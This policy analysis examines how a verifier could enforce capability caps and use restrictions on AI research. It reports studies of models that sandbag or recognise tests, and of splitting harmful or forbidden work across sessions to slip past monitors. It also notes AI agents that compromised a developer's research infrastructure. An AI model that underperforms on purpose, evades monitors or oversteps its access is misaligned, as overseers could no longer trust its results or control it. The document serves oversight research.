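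Verifiers can act on an open model only before its release. They could test it, fine-tune it on AI research tasks, and test it again. The fine-tuning is affordable, at 300 H100-hours per billion tokens. But they cannot test how much the model would improve with teacher models and training methods that don't exist yet. Alibaba released the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and the version tuned for chat scored about 27% on AIME 2024. Four months later, fine-tuning the base model on R1's outputs produced a model that scored 72.6%. No test in September could have used those outputs. A release rule therefore needs a wide margin below the cap, and whoever sets the rule has to guess how wide.

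Developers could instead try to make a model resistant to later training, for example by filtering research material out of its data or by making it "unlearn" the skill. Scher considers all such methods fragile at present, but perhaps still useful. Limits on release would also have to be international, because if one country allows publication, people everywhere can get the model. The closest precedent he finds for controlling a category of software across borders is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls and added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013. Export rules can't remove open models that people have already downloaded, and the methods for fine-tuning those models keep improving.

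## Capability caps: keeping the test result below the line

A developer can also keep using a model that exceeds the cap and make it look permitted. A verifier cannot observe a model's ability directly, so it has to rely on a test score or a date. The developer influences both, since it trains the model, hands it over for testing and knows best which tools help the model perform well.

### Submitting a weaker model

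A company usually has many versions of a model, including copies saved partway through training and smaller ones that are cheaper to run. It could send the verifier a weak version and do its research with the strongest. This costs almost nothing and takes only a few engineers. It can also happen without bad intent if the company submits its public version, in which safety training suppresses some abilities, while its researchers use a version without that training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing models whose abilities are not suppressed in this way.

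To detect substitution, the verifier needs proof that the model it tested is the one in use. Better tests don't help, because the score is genuine. Changes to the weights are easy to detect, because a short digital fingerprint computed from them will change too. Establishing which weights a chip is running is much harder, and Scher points to the proprietary nature of current AI hardware and software as an obstacle. As a cruder check, an inspector could rerun a sample of the company's logged requests on the tested model and compare the answers, but that only works if the logs are complete.

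### A false training date

The nine-month rule proposed by AI Futures Project avoids testing ability, so a developer gains nothing by making a model underperform. To evade the rule, the developer would have to lie about when the model finished training. If a model finished in July and the developer claims it finished in January, the developer gains six months.

A verifier can easily expose some false claims about when a model finished training by testing it on recent events. For example, a model that can accurately describe events from June did not finish training in January. But a final stage of training on mathematics or programming can add a lot of ability without adding any information about recent events. In that case, the verifier has to rely on training logs and records of chip use.

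Registering models as they are finished would be more reliable. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code for later audit, and the same ledger could hold fingerprints of model weights. A developer can't register a fingerprint before the weights exist. Once the ledger has run for nine months, every permitted model should have an entry at least nine months old. False dating is mainly a problem before then, when the permitted models are older than the ledger. After that, the developer would have to resort to substitution, running one model under another's fingerprint.

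### Training a model to underperform

If the verifier can prove which model is in use, the evader needs a single set of weights that performs badly in tests but well on real work. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". They usually study it by training a model to give weaker answers unless its input contains a cue they control. They can then include the cue to confirm that the model can still give stronger answers.

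The most realistic test so far is a game between two teams, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran it with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other team received the weights and had to find those two. It had 160 person-hours to work without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed.

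In the first phase, the testers judged only one of the five models correctly. They were suspicious of all three honest models and declared only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, fit to deploy. Cedar had 70 billion parameters but imitated the answers of a real model with 8 billion, so its mistakes looked natural. Yew, one of the honest models, was that same small model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and concluded that it was sandbagging.

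Training helped, although the testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. They fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a test task and then measured its score again. This showed that Cedar was sandbagging. They ran out of time to try it on the tasks where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. Later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. But Oak was hiding only 13 points, and one honest model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A large gain is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, and the testers could recover an ability much more easily than they could establish whether a model had hidden it.

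The game was harder than a real inspection in one way, because the testers were not allowed to work out which original models the five came from, whereas an inspector with the company's training records could compare a model with its earlier versions. It was easier in other ways, because the testers had the weights, which a company may refuse to hand over, and the tasks had clear correct answers. The game also involved only one testing team and ten models, counting a trial game, so it can't give a reliable detection rate.

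Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, worked with tasks closer to AI research. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write subtly faulty code whenever it saw a sign of a safety test. Its code passed about 65% of checks normally and about 20% when the sign was present. They then tried to recover the ability in two ways:

- Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, failed on the most thoroughly trained version. The model hardly ever produced a good attempt, so there was nothing to reinforce.
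- Fine-tuning on correct solutions restored full performance after about 100 training steps. The solutions came from a smaller model, filtered for quality, so a verifier doesn't necessarily need a stronger model to supply them.

Jang and colleagues also had another AI model read the code and the short explanations that came with it. This monitor reliably distinguished the sandbagger from honest weaker models, which seems to contradict the auditing game. The results probably differ because the sandbaggers learned to fail in different ways. Jang and colleagues' sandbaggers followed an explicit strategy and reasoned about it in writing, while Cedar copied a real weak model. The testers in the auditing game had also done fairly well in their trial round, against models that had learned to underperform from instructions. An AI monitor will probably catch careless sandbagging, but a competent developer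 can avoid detection.

The evidence for fine-tuning is more consistent. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovers a hidden ability, and that reinforcement learning is less reliable. Small random changes to the weights normally make a model worse, but in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) they often improved sandbagging models, and Jang and colleagues saw a temporary improvement too. A related method, which disturbs the model's internal activity, gave ambiguous results in the auditing game. All these experiments used models trained to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than ones that hide their abilities for other reasons.

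### Models that recognise tests

A sandbagging model needs to know when to underperform, and current models can often tell a test from real use without any special cue. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was rated as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each closed model family, the newest model did best, so later models are probably better still.

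Models also recognize tests without being asked whether they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a developer that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but in under 1% of real Claude conversations. The comparison is imperfect because most conversations don't resemble software repair tasks.

A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The first finding is only mildly reassuring for a capability cap, because a dishonest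 developer can train the model to behave differently when it recognises a test. Verifiers could make tests harder to recognise by drawing tasks from the company's own recent research, since those tasks would look like ordinary work.

### Why a low score proves little

Tests can underestimate a model even when both the developer and the model are honest. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. A model may fail a task it could do because the testers used the wrong prompt, poor tools or too little fine-tuning, and they have no principled way to tell whether they have found its best performance. A model may also learn a missing component of a skill from material it reads while working.

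Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in its first test. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. They concede that newer models may depend less on such tools, which would narrow the gap.

Fine-tuning does not remove the difficulty, because it needs examples of success. Humans can supply these for known kinds of task, but not for something no human has yet done. In AI research, verifiers can collect plenty of examples of fast, correct code. They will find it much harder to produce examples of well-chosen research directions, especially if the AI system is better than they are at choosing them.

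Barnett and Thiergart do see a role for tests against human misuse, where the testers only have to be better than the attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. In its report, DeepMind similarly suggests testing a model with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing power as a motivated bad actor would use. It acknowledges that the result can always be improved further and that the right amount of effort is an open question. This approach is less useful for a capability cap, because the verifier has to outdo the developer, who built the model and works with it every day.

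Later work has not overturned the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined DeepMind's formal argument that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision when the model's workings are unknown. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still lists two objections as open, that a model may recognise tests and that tools, memory or context may add ability. It describes the case for relying on safeguards instead of claims of inability as strong. A regulator can do this when deciding on a release, but a verifier cannot do it when checking a capability cap, because complying with the cap means the model lacks the ability.

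*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. If the method worked on large models, it could help separate cheating from ordinary improvement. So far, the evidence for it comes largely from mathematics and toy models.

A regulator could avoid part of the dispute by applying the cap to the highest score a model reaches after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts. It would then not matter whether the model had hidden its ability or learned it during the test. Some models with no hidden ability would exceed the cap, so the regulator would have to allow for this when setting it. The score would still not be an upper bound on the model's ability, since the developer may put in more effort than the rule prescribes.

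### The 5% limit on code

Scher's example of a training rule limits code to 5% of the training data and also requires a low score on AI research benchmarks. To check the data limit, a verifier has to identify the data that trained the model and then classify it as code or non-code. A developer could label code as ordinary text or leave it off the list of training data. Even honest people will disagree about how to classify some material, such as programming textbooks and web pages that mix code with discussion.

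Large-scale mislabelling would be easy to find in a complete list of the training data. Llama 3's training data was about 17% code, so its developer would have had to relabel some 12% of the whole to appear to meet the 5% limit. An inspector who read 1,000 random passages declared as non-code would then find more than 120 that were code, or about one in eight. The developer could legally dilute the code with other text instead, but keeping the same 2.55 trillion tokens of code at 5% would take 51 trillion tokens in total and 3.4 times the training compute.

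A sample of 1,000 passages would probably miss a small, concentrated dose of training data, such as a billion tokens of excellent code. To detect it, the inspector would need a record of each training stage and proof that the record is complete. Existing methods cannot yet reliably provide that proof.

### What the verifier needs

AI Futures Project thinks verifiers could probably detect sandbagging by fine-tuning models on AI research tasks and having AI auditors review all of a company's AI research for signs that someone had trained a model to underperform.

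The experiments support the first half of this for tasks with checkable answers, although fine-tuning is better at recovering ability than at proving deceit. The second half is less certain. Training a model to underperform leaves code, data and a training run in the records, but the run can be small. Jang and colleagues needed only 180 fine-tuning steps for their most resistant coding model, and a company could leave such a run out of the records. If auditors find one, it may have an innocent explanation, because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and safety researchers build sandbagging models to study them. Scher adds that inspectors would have to ensure that the right code is reviewed every time and that nobody can fool the AI reviewing it.

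| Check | What the verifier needs | What it can expose | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Permission to run the model | Careless underperformance | A good imitation of a weaker model |
| Fine-tuning, then testing | Weights or a trustworthy way to train them, plus correct examples | Most hidden ability seen in experiments | Abilities for which no examples exist |
| Random changes to the weights | Weights | Some underperformance | Results vary between models |
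| Review of training records | Complete logs, code and data | Training to underperform, false dates, mislabelled data | Runs missing from the records |
| Matching fingerprints | Registered weights and proof of what the chips run | Substitution, false dates | Chips outside the monitoring system |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a verifier can layer several checks so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. This works best if the checks have different weaknesses. If a model is sandbagging, two benchmarks may both understate its capability, but a review of its training records could still reveal the sandbagging.

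Access to weights will be the hardest thing to negotiate between states, because someone could steal a copy held by a foreign inspectorate. The inspectors could instead fine-tune the model inside the developer's secure facility, but then they would be using the developer's machines and would need assurance that nobody had tampered with them. A domestic regulator can demand the weights by law and punish a company that submits the wrong ones.

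## Use restrictions: splitting research into permitted tasks

A verifier enforces a use restriction by reading the model's work. An evader can divide a forbidden project into tasks that each look permitted and give the model one task at a time. This needs no extra chips and no training, and it works with any model the evader may legally run.

### How a monitor reads a model's work

A second AI system, called a monitor, usually reads what the first one is asked and what it does. The monitor gives each message or session a suspicion score. If the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen, the system stops the session or passes it to a human reviewer. A low threshold catches more forbidden work but also flags more innocent work, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

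The cheapest monitors assess each message alone, others assess the whole conversation, and the most thorough combine evidence from all of a user's sessions. Scher counts automated monitoring of inference among the best methods for declared organisations. To protect privacy and trade secrets, he would bring in human reviewers only when the software finds something. Developers also have their own reasons to build such tools. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommended that frontier developers be able to detect when AI agents inside the company misuse computing power for unauthorised training or large amounts of inference.

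### An optimiser test in pieces

An optimiser is the rule by which training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data. A much better one would reach the same ability with far less computing power, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on it. Suppose a team wants to test a new optimiser with the help of a monitored model. It needs five things:

- a function that applies the new rule to a large array of numbers;
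- a clean set of text to train on;
- a script that runs the same program many times with different settings;
- a statistical test of whether the new rule's lead is larger than the random variation between runs;
- a chart of the results.

Each of these tasks is everyday work. Climate scientists write functions that update large arrays, retailers clean text, and drug companies compare noisy sets of curves. A monitor that sees only one of the tasks has little reason to object, and an objection would nearly always be wrong. A monitor that sees all five could probably recognise an optimiser test, but it couldn't tell whether the optimiser is meant for a general-purpose model or for a permitted one that reads X-rays, because the tasks are much the same for both.

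Splitting the research also makes the model less useful. A model that sees only the statistics can't point out that the experiment was badly designed, and other people or another model must plan the work and combine the results. People who do this are potential witnesses, while a weaker model running outside the monitored system would plan less well. The evader therefore gets fast coding and analysis, but much less help with choosing what to investigate. Nobody has measured how much of the speed-up from automated research would remain.

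### What studies of task splitting have found

The strongest studies of task splitting deal with other kinds of misuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that safe models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model without safeguards split the questions into parts for GPT-5 and combined the replies, the pair got about half right, although the weak model alone did little better than guessing. Splitting lowered accuracy on harmless questions that a strong model would answer directly.

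Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the split questions. They measured success by the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing. A standard safety classifier scored 60% on single prompts, and training it on examples of the attack raised this to 76%. A better method kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model judge them together. The larger model scored 71% on single prompts and 86% on users. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, still fell when harmful prompts were a smaller share of a user's history.

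In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared ways of delivering the same split task. They asked nine models for the components of a phishing kit or an incendiary device, in 1,080 runs. On average, the models supplied at least half of the components in 19% of runs when all the requests came in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a conversation, and 37% when each request had its own session. Separate sessions made no meaningful difference for some models, including GPT-5.4.

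Their detection method, also called Magnet, starts from an expert-written list of the components each attack requires. After every session, an AI system identifies the components the model has supplied, and the method adds them to the user's inventory. It flags the user once the inventory covers a large enough part of any attack. Unlike a method that keeps only the most suspicious messages, it doesn't require predicting which harmless-looking piece will matter later.

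*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested monitors on simulated business agents, using 26 attacks spread over many sessions and 28 harmless histories, half of which resembled attacks. In an easier version of the test, a monitor that judged one session at a time caught all 26 attacks. After an AI system reworded the sessions that gave the attacks away, the same monitor caught 14. A monitor that read every session in order did no better, even though the full record fitted easily into its memory. A monitor that read only the 50 most significant messages did best.

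In the largest and most recent of these studies, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 records of AI agents at work, including 582 in which a user split a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests within one conversation. Their monitors did well when given the whole conversation.

| Study | What the monitor reads | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
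|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman | One session at a time | 45% | About 2% |
| Isak and Dressman | The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72% | About 4% |
| Isak and Dressman | Inventory of components from all sessions | 75% | About 4% |
| Azarafrooz, harder version | One session at a time | 54% | 21% of ordinary cases, 64% of lookalikes |
| Azarafrooz, harder version | Everything, in order | 50% | None of the ordinary cases, 50% of lookalikes |
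| Azarafrooz, harder version | Selection of 50 messages | 73% | None of the ordinary cases, 21% of lookalikes |
| Pramod and colleagues | The current message | 78% | Up to 10%, by design |
| Pramod and colleagues | The whole conversation | 94–96% | Up to 10%, by design |

Isak and Dressman report precision instead of false alarm rates. The rates in the table are calculated from their figures by assuming that half of their 336 test cases were attacks, which fits all the published numbers. The 21% rate for lookalikes in Azarafrooz's study is based on 3 cases out of 14, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 5% and 50%.

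The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested were much worse at timing. In at most half of the split attacks, the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it completed its goal. Most of the other alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early alarms would suit a verifier who wants to stop a research project before it produces results, but they would often flag legal projects too, because forbidden and legal research share these preparatory steps.

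### The false-alarm calculation

Half of the cases in a typical test are harmful, whereas forbidden research would be very rare in real traffic. Suppose a verifier monitors ten million sessions a day and 100 of them are illicit. A monitor that catches 90% of the illicit sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If each alarm took 15 minutes to review, the verifier would need over 300 full-time reviewers. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also far lower than any in the table. At the 10% rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, the monitor would raise a million false alarms a day.

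A second, stronger monitor could check the alarms first. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, about 180 alarms would remain, 81 of them true. This helps when the first monitor has misread a session. It helps much less against splitting, because when a session contains only a piece of ordinary statistics, the evidence a stronger monitor would need is in other sessions.

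The verifier gets far fewer alarms if the monitor judges whole projects instead of single sessions. Suppose the sessions of a 30-day month belong to 500,000 projects with 600 sessions each, and five of these projects are illicit. If the monitor judges each project once, with the same error rates as before, it produces four or five true alarms and 500 false ones. The share of true alarms is no higher, because illicit projects are as rare as illicit sessions were. But the verifier has about 500 alarms a month instead of 300,000, and can investigate each one properly.

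A monitor that is almost useless on single sessions can still be valuable over a month, because a project contains more evidence than a session. If splitting works so well that the monitor flags only 1% of illicit sessions, compared with 0.1% of innocent ones, an illicit project collects six flags a month on average and an innocent one 0.6. If the flags are independent, an illicit project has a 55% chance of getting at least six, and an innocent one about 0.004%. A verifier who investigates every project with at least six flags would find about three of the five illicit projects and have about 20 false alarms.

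Flags concentrate on innocent projects that look like forbidden research, so they are not independent. If 1% of all projects are legal machine learning work that the monitor flags as often as illicit work, the same rule produces about 2,800 false alarms a month, or 1,000 for every illicit project it finds. The monitor's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how well it can separate forbidden research from similar legal work, and the average false alarm rate is a poor measure of that.

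The verifier can also use what it knows about organisations to judge only those with the staff and chips to make use of frontier research. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, and three of them run one illicit project each. With the original error rates, the verifier would get about three true alarms and one false one. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged 21% of the innocent organisations, as the best monitor did with lookalikes in Azarafrooz's study, the verifier would get about 210 false alarms a month. Many would concern the same organisations each time, so inspectors would not have to investigate each alarm from scratch. But they would miss the two illicit projects elsewhere.

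### Work spread over accounts, firms and models

To combine evidence, the verifier has to know which sessions belong together. Isak and Dressman assume that all of an attacker's requests come from one identifiable user, as do Brown and colleagues. If the attacker uses several accounts, each account's history contains only part of the project, and the provider has to connect the accounts by other means. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints and network addresses, but have not tested these against an attacker who adapts.

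An evader could spread the tasks across thousands of accounts, as companies copying Claude have done with their prompts. According to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says such networks also spread their traffic over other companies' cloud platforms. It still recognised the campaigns by their pattern, but copying a model takes a huge number of similar prompts, while a research project needs fewer and more varied ones. The same method would probably work less well against research.

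If the evader uses several providers, no single provider has the whole record, so each may honestly report that it found nothing, however good its monitor is. An inspectorate with access to all of them could combine their records, but it would have to store and compare the work of millions of innocent customers, including their trade secrets. Different models also have different weak points. Isak and Dressman kept each attack within one family of models and expect an attacker who used several to succeed more often.

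Sessions are easier to attribute when a known developer runs its own models. They all take place on the developer's own chips, and an inspector with full access can assign them to teams and projects without guessing who is behind an account. Requiring each session to carry a registered project number would make this easier still, although a company could register a project under a false description. The inspector would still have difficulty distinguishing prohibited research from the enormous amount of legal machine learning that such a company does.

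### How far the results carry over to AI research

Task splitting has worked in a real attack. Azarafrooz describes a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80–90% of an intrusion in steps that each looked harmless. The attackers had presented the work as authorised security testing. AI research is at least as easy to divide, since human teams already split it into separate tasks.

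The detection rates are less likely to carry over. Detection will probably be worse than in these studies, and false alarms more frequent. A phishing kit has a known set of components, and few honest users need all of them. An expert could write a similar list for an optimiser test, but thousands of legitimate teams would do everything on it every week. Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and the most valuable research may follow a plan that nobody has written down before.

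The people being monitored will also try harder to evade the monitor. Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the monitor, and Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary. A state or a leading AI company could study the monitor for months. Model refusals provide some protection in the misuse studies but none here, because the state or company could remove the model's tendency to refuse.

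In some ways, split-up research is easier to detect than split-up cybercrime. A phishing kit takes a handful of sessions, but a serious research project may take hundreds or thousands, and each one gives the verifier more evidence. A criminal also assembles the pieces on a private computer, while a company usually keeps its code in a shared repository, where an inspector can read the assembled code. Isak and Dressman cite a benchmark by Steinberg and Gal in which coding agents built a security flaw through a series of innocent-looking tasks. AI reviewers that saw the resulting code approved only about one in four of the flawed changes. New training methods may be harder to recognise than security flaws, but reading the assembled code avoids much of the problem that splitting creates.

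Even with code, a monitor needs more than a longer history to detect a split task. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that simply saw more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they built up caught it. A use restriction should therefore require a running record for each project, which inspectors should compare with the code the project produces.

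### Chips without a monitor

All of this applies only to monitored chips. Scher points out that inference needs relatively few chips, so monitoring the content of inference could give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Most verification proposals address larger uses of computing power; *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for example, deals with the use of thousands of chips for several months.

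By a rough calculation, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could run around 200 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each writing 50 tokens per second day and night. The model fits into the cluster's memory at one byte per parameter. It uses 37 billion parameters to generate each token, at about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. If the chips reach 5% of their rated speed (an assumption, since generating text uses chips less efficiently than training), the cluster produces about 11,000 tokens per second. A larger model would allow fewer copies, and experiments would compete for the same chips.

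An evader with such a cluster doesn't need to split research into permitted tasks, because nobody reads the sessions. But the evader needs the model's weights, so the model must be open-weight or stolen. Monitoring is therefore most useful for models that run only in their maker's data centres. A use restriction stops being effective for a given level of ability once an open-weight model reaches that level, which currently happens less than a year after a closed model does.

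## Use restrictions: calling research product engineering or safety work

A company can disguise forbidden AI research by relabelling it, which means presenting it under a permitted heading, usually product engineering or safety work. Relabelling takes almost no effort. The company doesn't have to split the research into small tasks, so it can give its model the entire problem and keep the full benefit of automation. The description may even be true, because much of the work at an AI company serves both a current product and the next model, and the company only has to leave out the second purpose.

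Inference code that speeds up responses to customers also lets a developer run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips. Training data for a coding product can raise the next model's general ability. A test of whether a model can maintain a bank's software is useful to the bank, but the developer can also use it to learn which of two training methods worked better. Safety research overlaps with capability research so much that AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two.

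A rule could define forbidden research by its activities, purpose or effect. Activities are the easiest to observe, but permitted and forbidden research involve the same ones, such as writing code and running experiments. Purpose separates them better, but a project can have two genuine purposes, and outsiders cannot see which one mattered more. The rule is ultimately meant to control effects, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues partly defines forbidden research this way, by restricting training methods that would significantly raise capabilities. But nobody knows the effect when the work begins, and Scher names the difficulty of predicting where research will lead as an obstacle to reviewing it in advance.

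### Three borderline projects

In the first project, a team asks an AI system to double the speed of inference, the process by which the company's model writes text, which would make the product cheaper to run. But reinforcement learning also uses much of its computing power to write text, because the model attempts each task many times. If writing takes 80% of the chip time in a training run (an assumption), doubling its speed cuts the total by 40%. The draft agreement restricts methods that sharply reduce the computing power needed for training, so it could forbid using this code in the training cluster even if the same code is legal in the customer service.

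A reviewer would have to ask where the code runs, who requested it, and whether the team measured its gains on customers' requests or on training workloads. The reviewer can answer the first question from deployment records, and could approve the project on condition that the code stays out of training. But the company's AI researchers would still run faster. AI Futures Project accepts a similar gap even in its strictest option, a full pause on frontier training, under which people would keep making inference more efficient.

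The second project is a set of training data. A company that sells a coding assistant to banks wants it to be better at translating old programs into modern languages. The company has its AI system write 20,000 exercises with automatic tests, then trains the assistant on them. The assistant improves at the banks' work and probably at programming in general, including the programming used in AI research.

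Here the reviewer should ask how closely the exercises resemble the customers' work and whether they later went into the training data of the company's general model. Reading a sample would help with the first question. If 19,000 exercises concern old banking programs and 1,000 concern scripts for training AI models, the company has to explain the 1,000. Even that many can matter, since *s1* nearly doubled a model's score in competition mathematics with 1,000 examples. Scher suggests that an agreement could restrict the subjects that training data may cover. This would work for data on medicine or law, but programming is a single subject that covers both what the banks need and what AI researchers need.

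The third project is a safety experiment. Models that learn by trial and reward sometimes learn to cheat, for example by writing code that passes an automatic test without doing the task. A safety team builds a detector for cheating and penalises it during training. The resulting model is more trustworthy, but it is also more capable, because the reward now measures real success and the developer can train for longer before the scores become meaningless. The reviewer cannot separate the safety gain from the capability gain, because both come from the same change.

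A more useful question is how large the experiment needs to be. A small, older model may be enough to test whether the detector works. If the team uses the newest model and keeps training it long after answering the safety question, the experiment looks more like product development. The reviewer should also ask what happens to the trained model afterwards, since a safety experiment rarely requires selling it.

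OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a real case in which these questions would arise. In July 2026, OpenAI restricted its training systems after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Until August 6, most of the computing power in its reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models, its most advanced, went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. There is no reason to think this description is false, but an inspector enforcing a ban on capability research would still need to know whether those runs also improved the models and whether OpenAI kept the resulting weights.

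### How much companies relabel when it pays

Nobody has measured how much AI companies would relabel under a use restriction, because no such restriction exists. There are good figures for a similar practice in corporate tax. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied China's InnoCom programme, which lowers a company's income tax rate to 15% if its spending on research and development exceeds a set share of its sales. After a reform in 2008, the ordinary rate was 25% and the threshold was 6% of sales for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. A company just below its threshold could therefore save a lot of tax by classifying slightly more of its spending as research.

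Chen and colleagues used tax records from 2008 to 2011, which cover about 300,000 manufacturing companies a year. They first counted the companies at each level of reported research. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not above the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which already had low tax rates before 2008, began to cluster only after the reform.

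Some of these companies had probably increased their research. To find out how many had only relabelled other costs, Chen and colleagues looked at the rest of the accounts. Chinese accounting rules count research spending as an administrative expense, along with items such as office salaries and business travel. If a company relabels travel as research, its other administrative expenses fall. Among large companies, these other expenses dropped at the threshold by 0.8% of sales, equal to about a quarter of the research they needed to report. The drop doesn't prove relabelling, because a company could have moved money from administration to real research or corrected an earlier undercount. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which companies choose between doing research and relabelling other costs, and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

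Chinese companies wanted the research label, while an AI company under a use restriction would want to avoid it, so the 24.2% is not a forecast. AI Futures Project's minimum share for safety research is closer to the Chinese case, because a company would benefit from labeling more of its work as safety research. If 24.2% of a 25% safety share were really capability research, that research would use about 6% of the company's computing power, more than the 5% that the proposal leaves for improving capabilities.

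The type of cheating the companies chose is probably more useful to a verifier than the amount. They could also have qualified by under-reporting their sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. Trading partners hold invoices for a company's sales and the tax office keeps a record of them, but the company alone decides whether a trip counts as research, just as an AI company alone decides what to call a project. Companies relabelled expenses even though every applicant to InnoCom had to undergo a special audit.

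Relabelling is hard to detect in one company's accounts and much easier to detect across thousands of companies. A verifier has only a few frontier developers to compare, but it can compare each one with its own past if it has records from before the restriction. If reported research shrinks and reported product engineering grows in the month the restriction begins, while the same people use the same chips, the company should have to explain the change.

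Such a shift can happen within days. On August 7, OpenAI limited its Astra model to higher-security research environments because the model might have dangerous cyber abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that Astra-class models had previously used about a quarter of the total. OpenAI did this openly and broke no rule. It expects computing power to move to other uses whenever new controls take effect, so a verifier should watch the permitted work most similar to the forbidden work.

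### Companies' own measures of AI research

A verifier might try to use a classification that developers have already accepted. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of how much AI contributes to their research. Both drew on *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It adapts a method economists use to break jobs into tasks. Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

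Anthropic applied the scale to internal records such as Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI used the six phases to sort the text its coding agents produced. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and experiment monitoring had also grown noticeably, while high-level planning remained a very small share.

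Neither measure can define what a use restriction forbids, because both classify work by activity rather than purpose. Epoch AI's list includes keeping the service stable for customers, which no proposed restriction would ban. It also puts code for safety experiments in the same category as code for capability experiments. A company could publish accurate figures for all sixty tasks without revealing whether any of the work was forbidden.

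The categories could still help find suspicious projects. If a team says it is improving customer support but its agents spend most of their time designing experiments and comparing training methods, an inspector has reason to look closer. The inspector would need to apply the categories independently, since the companies' current figures depend on their own choices. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects, and its figures leave out some use of agents. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that letting AI systems rate AI-generated work is risky.

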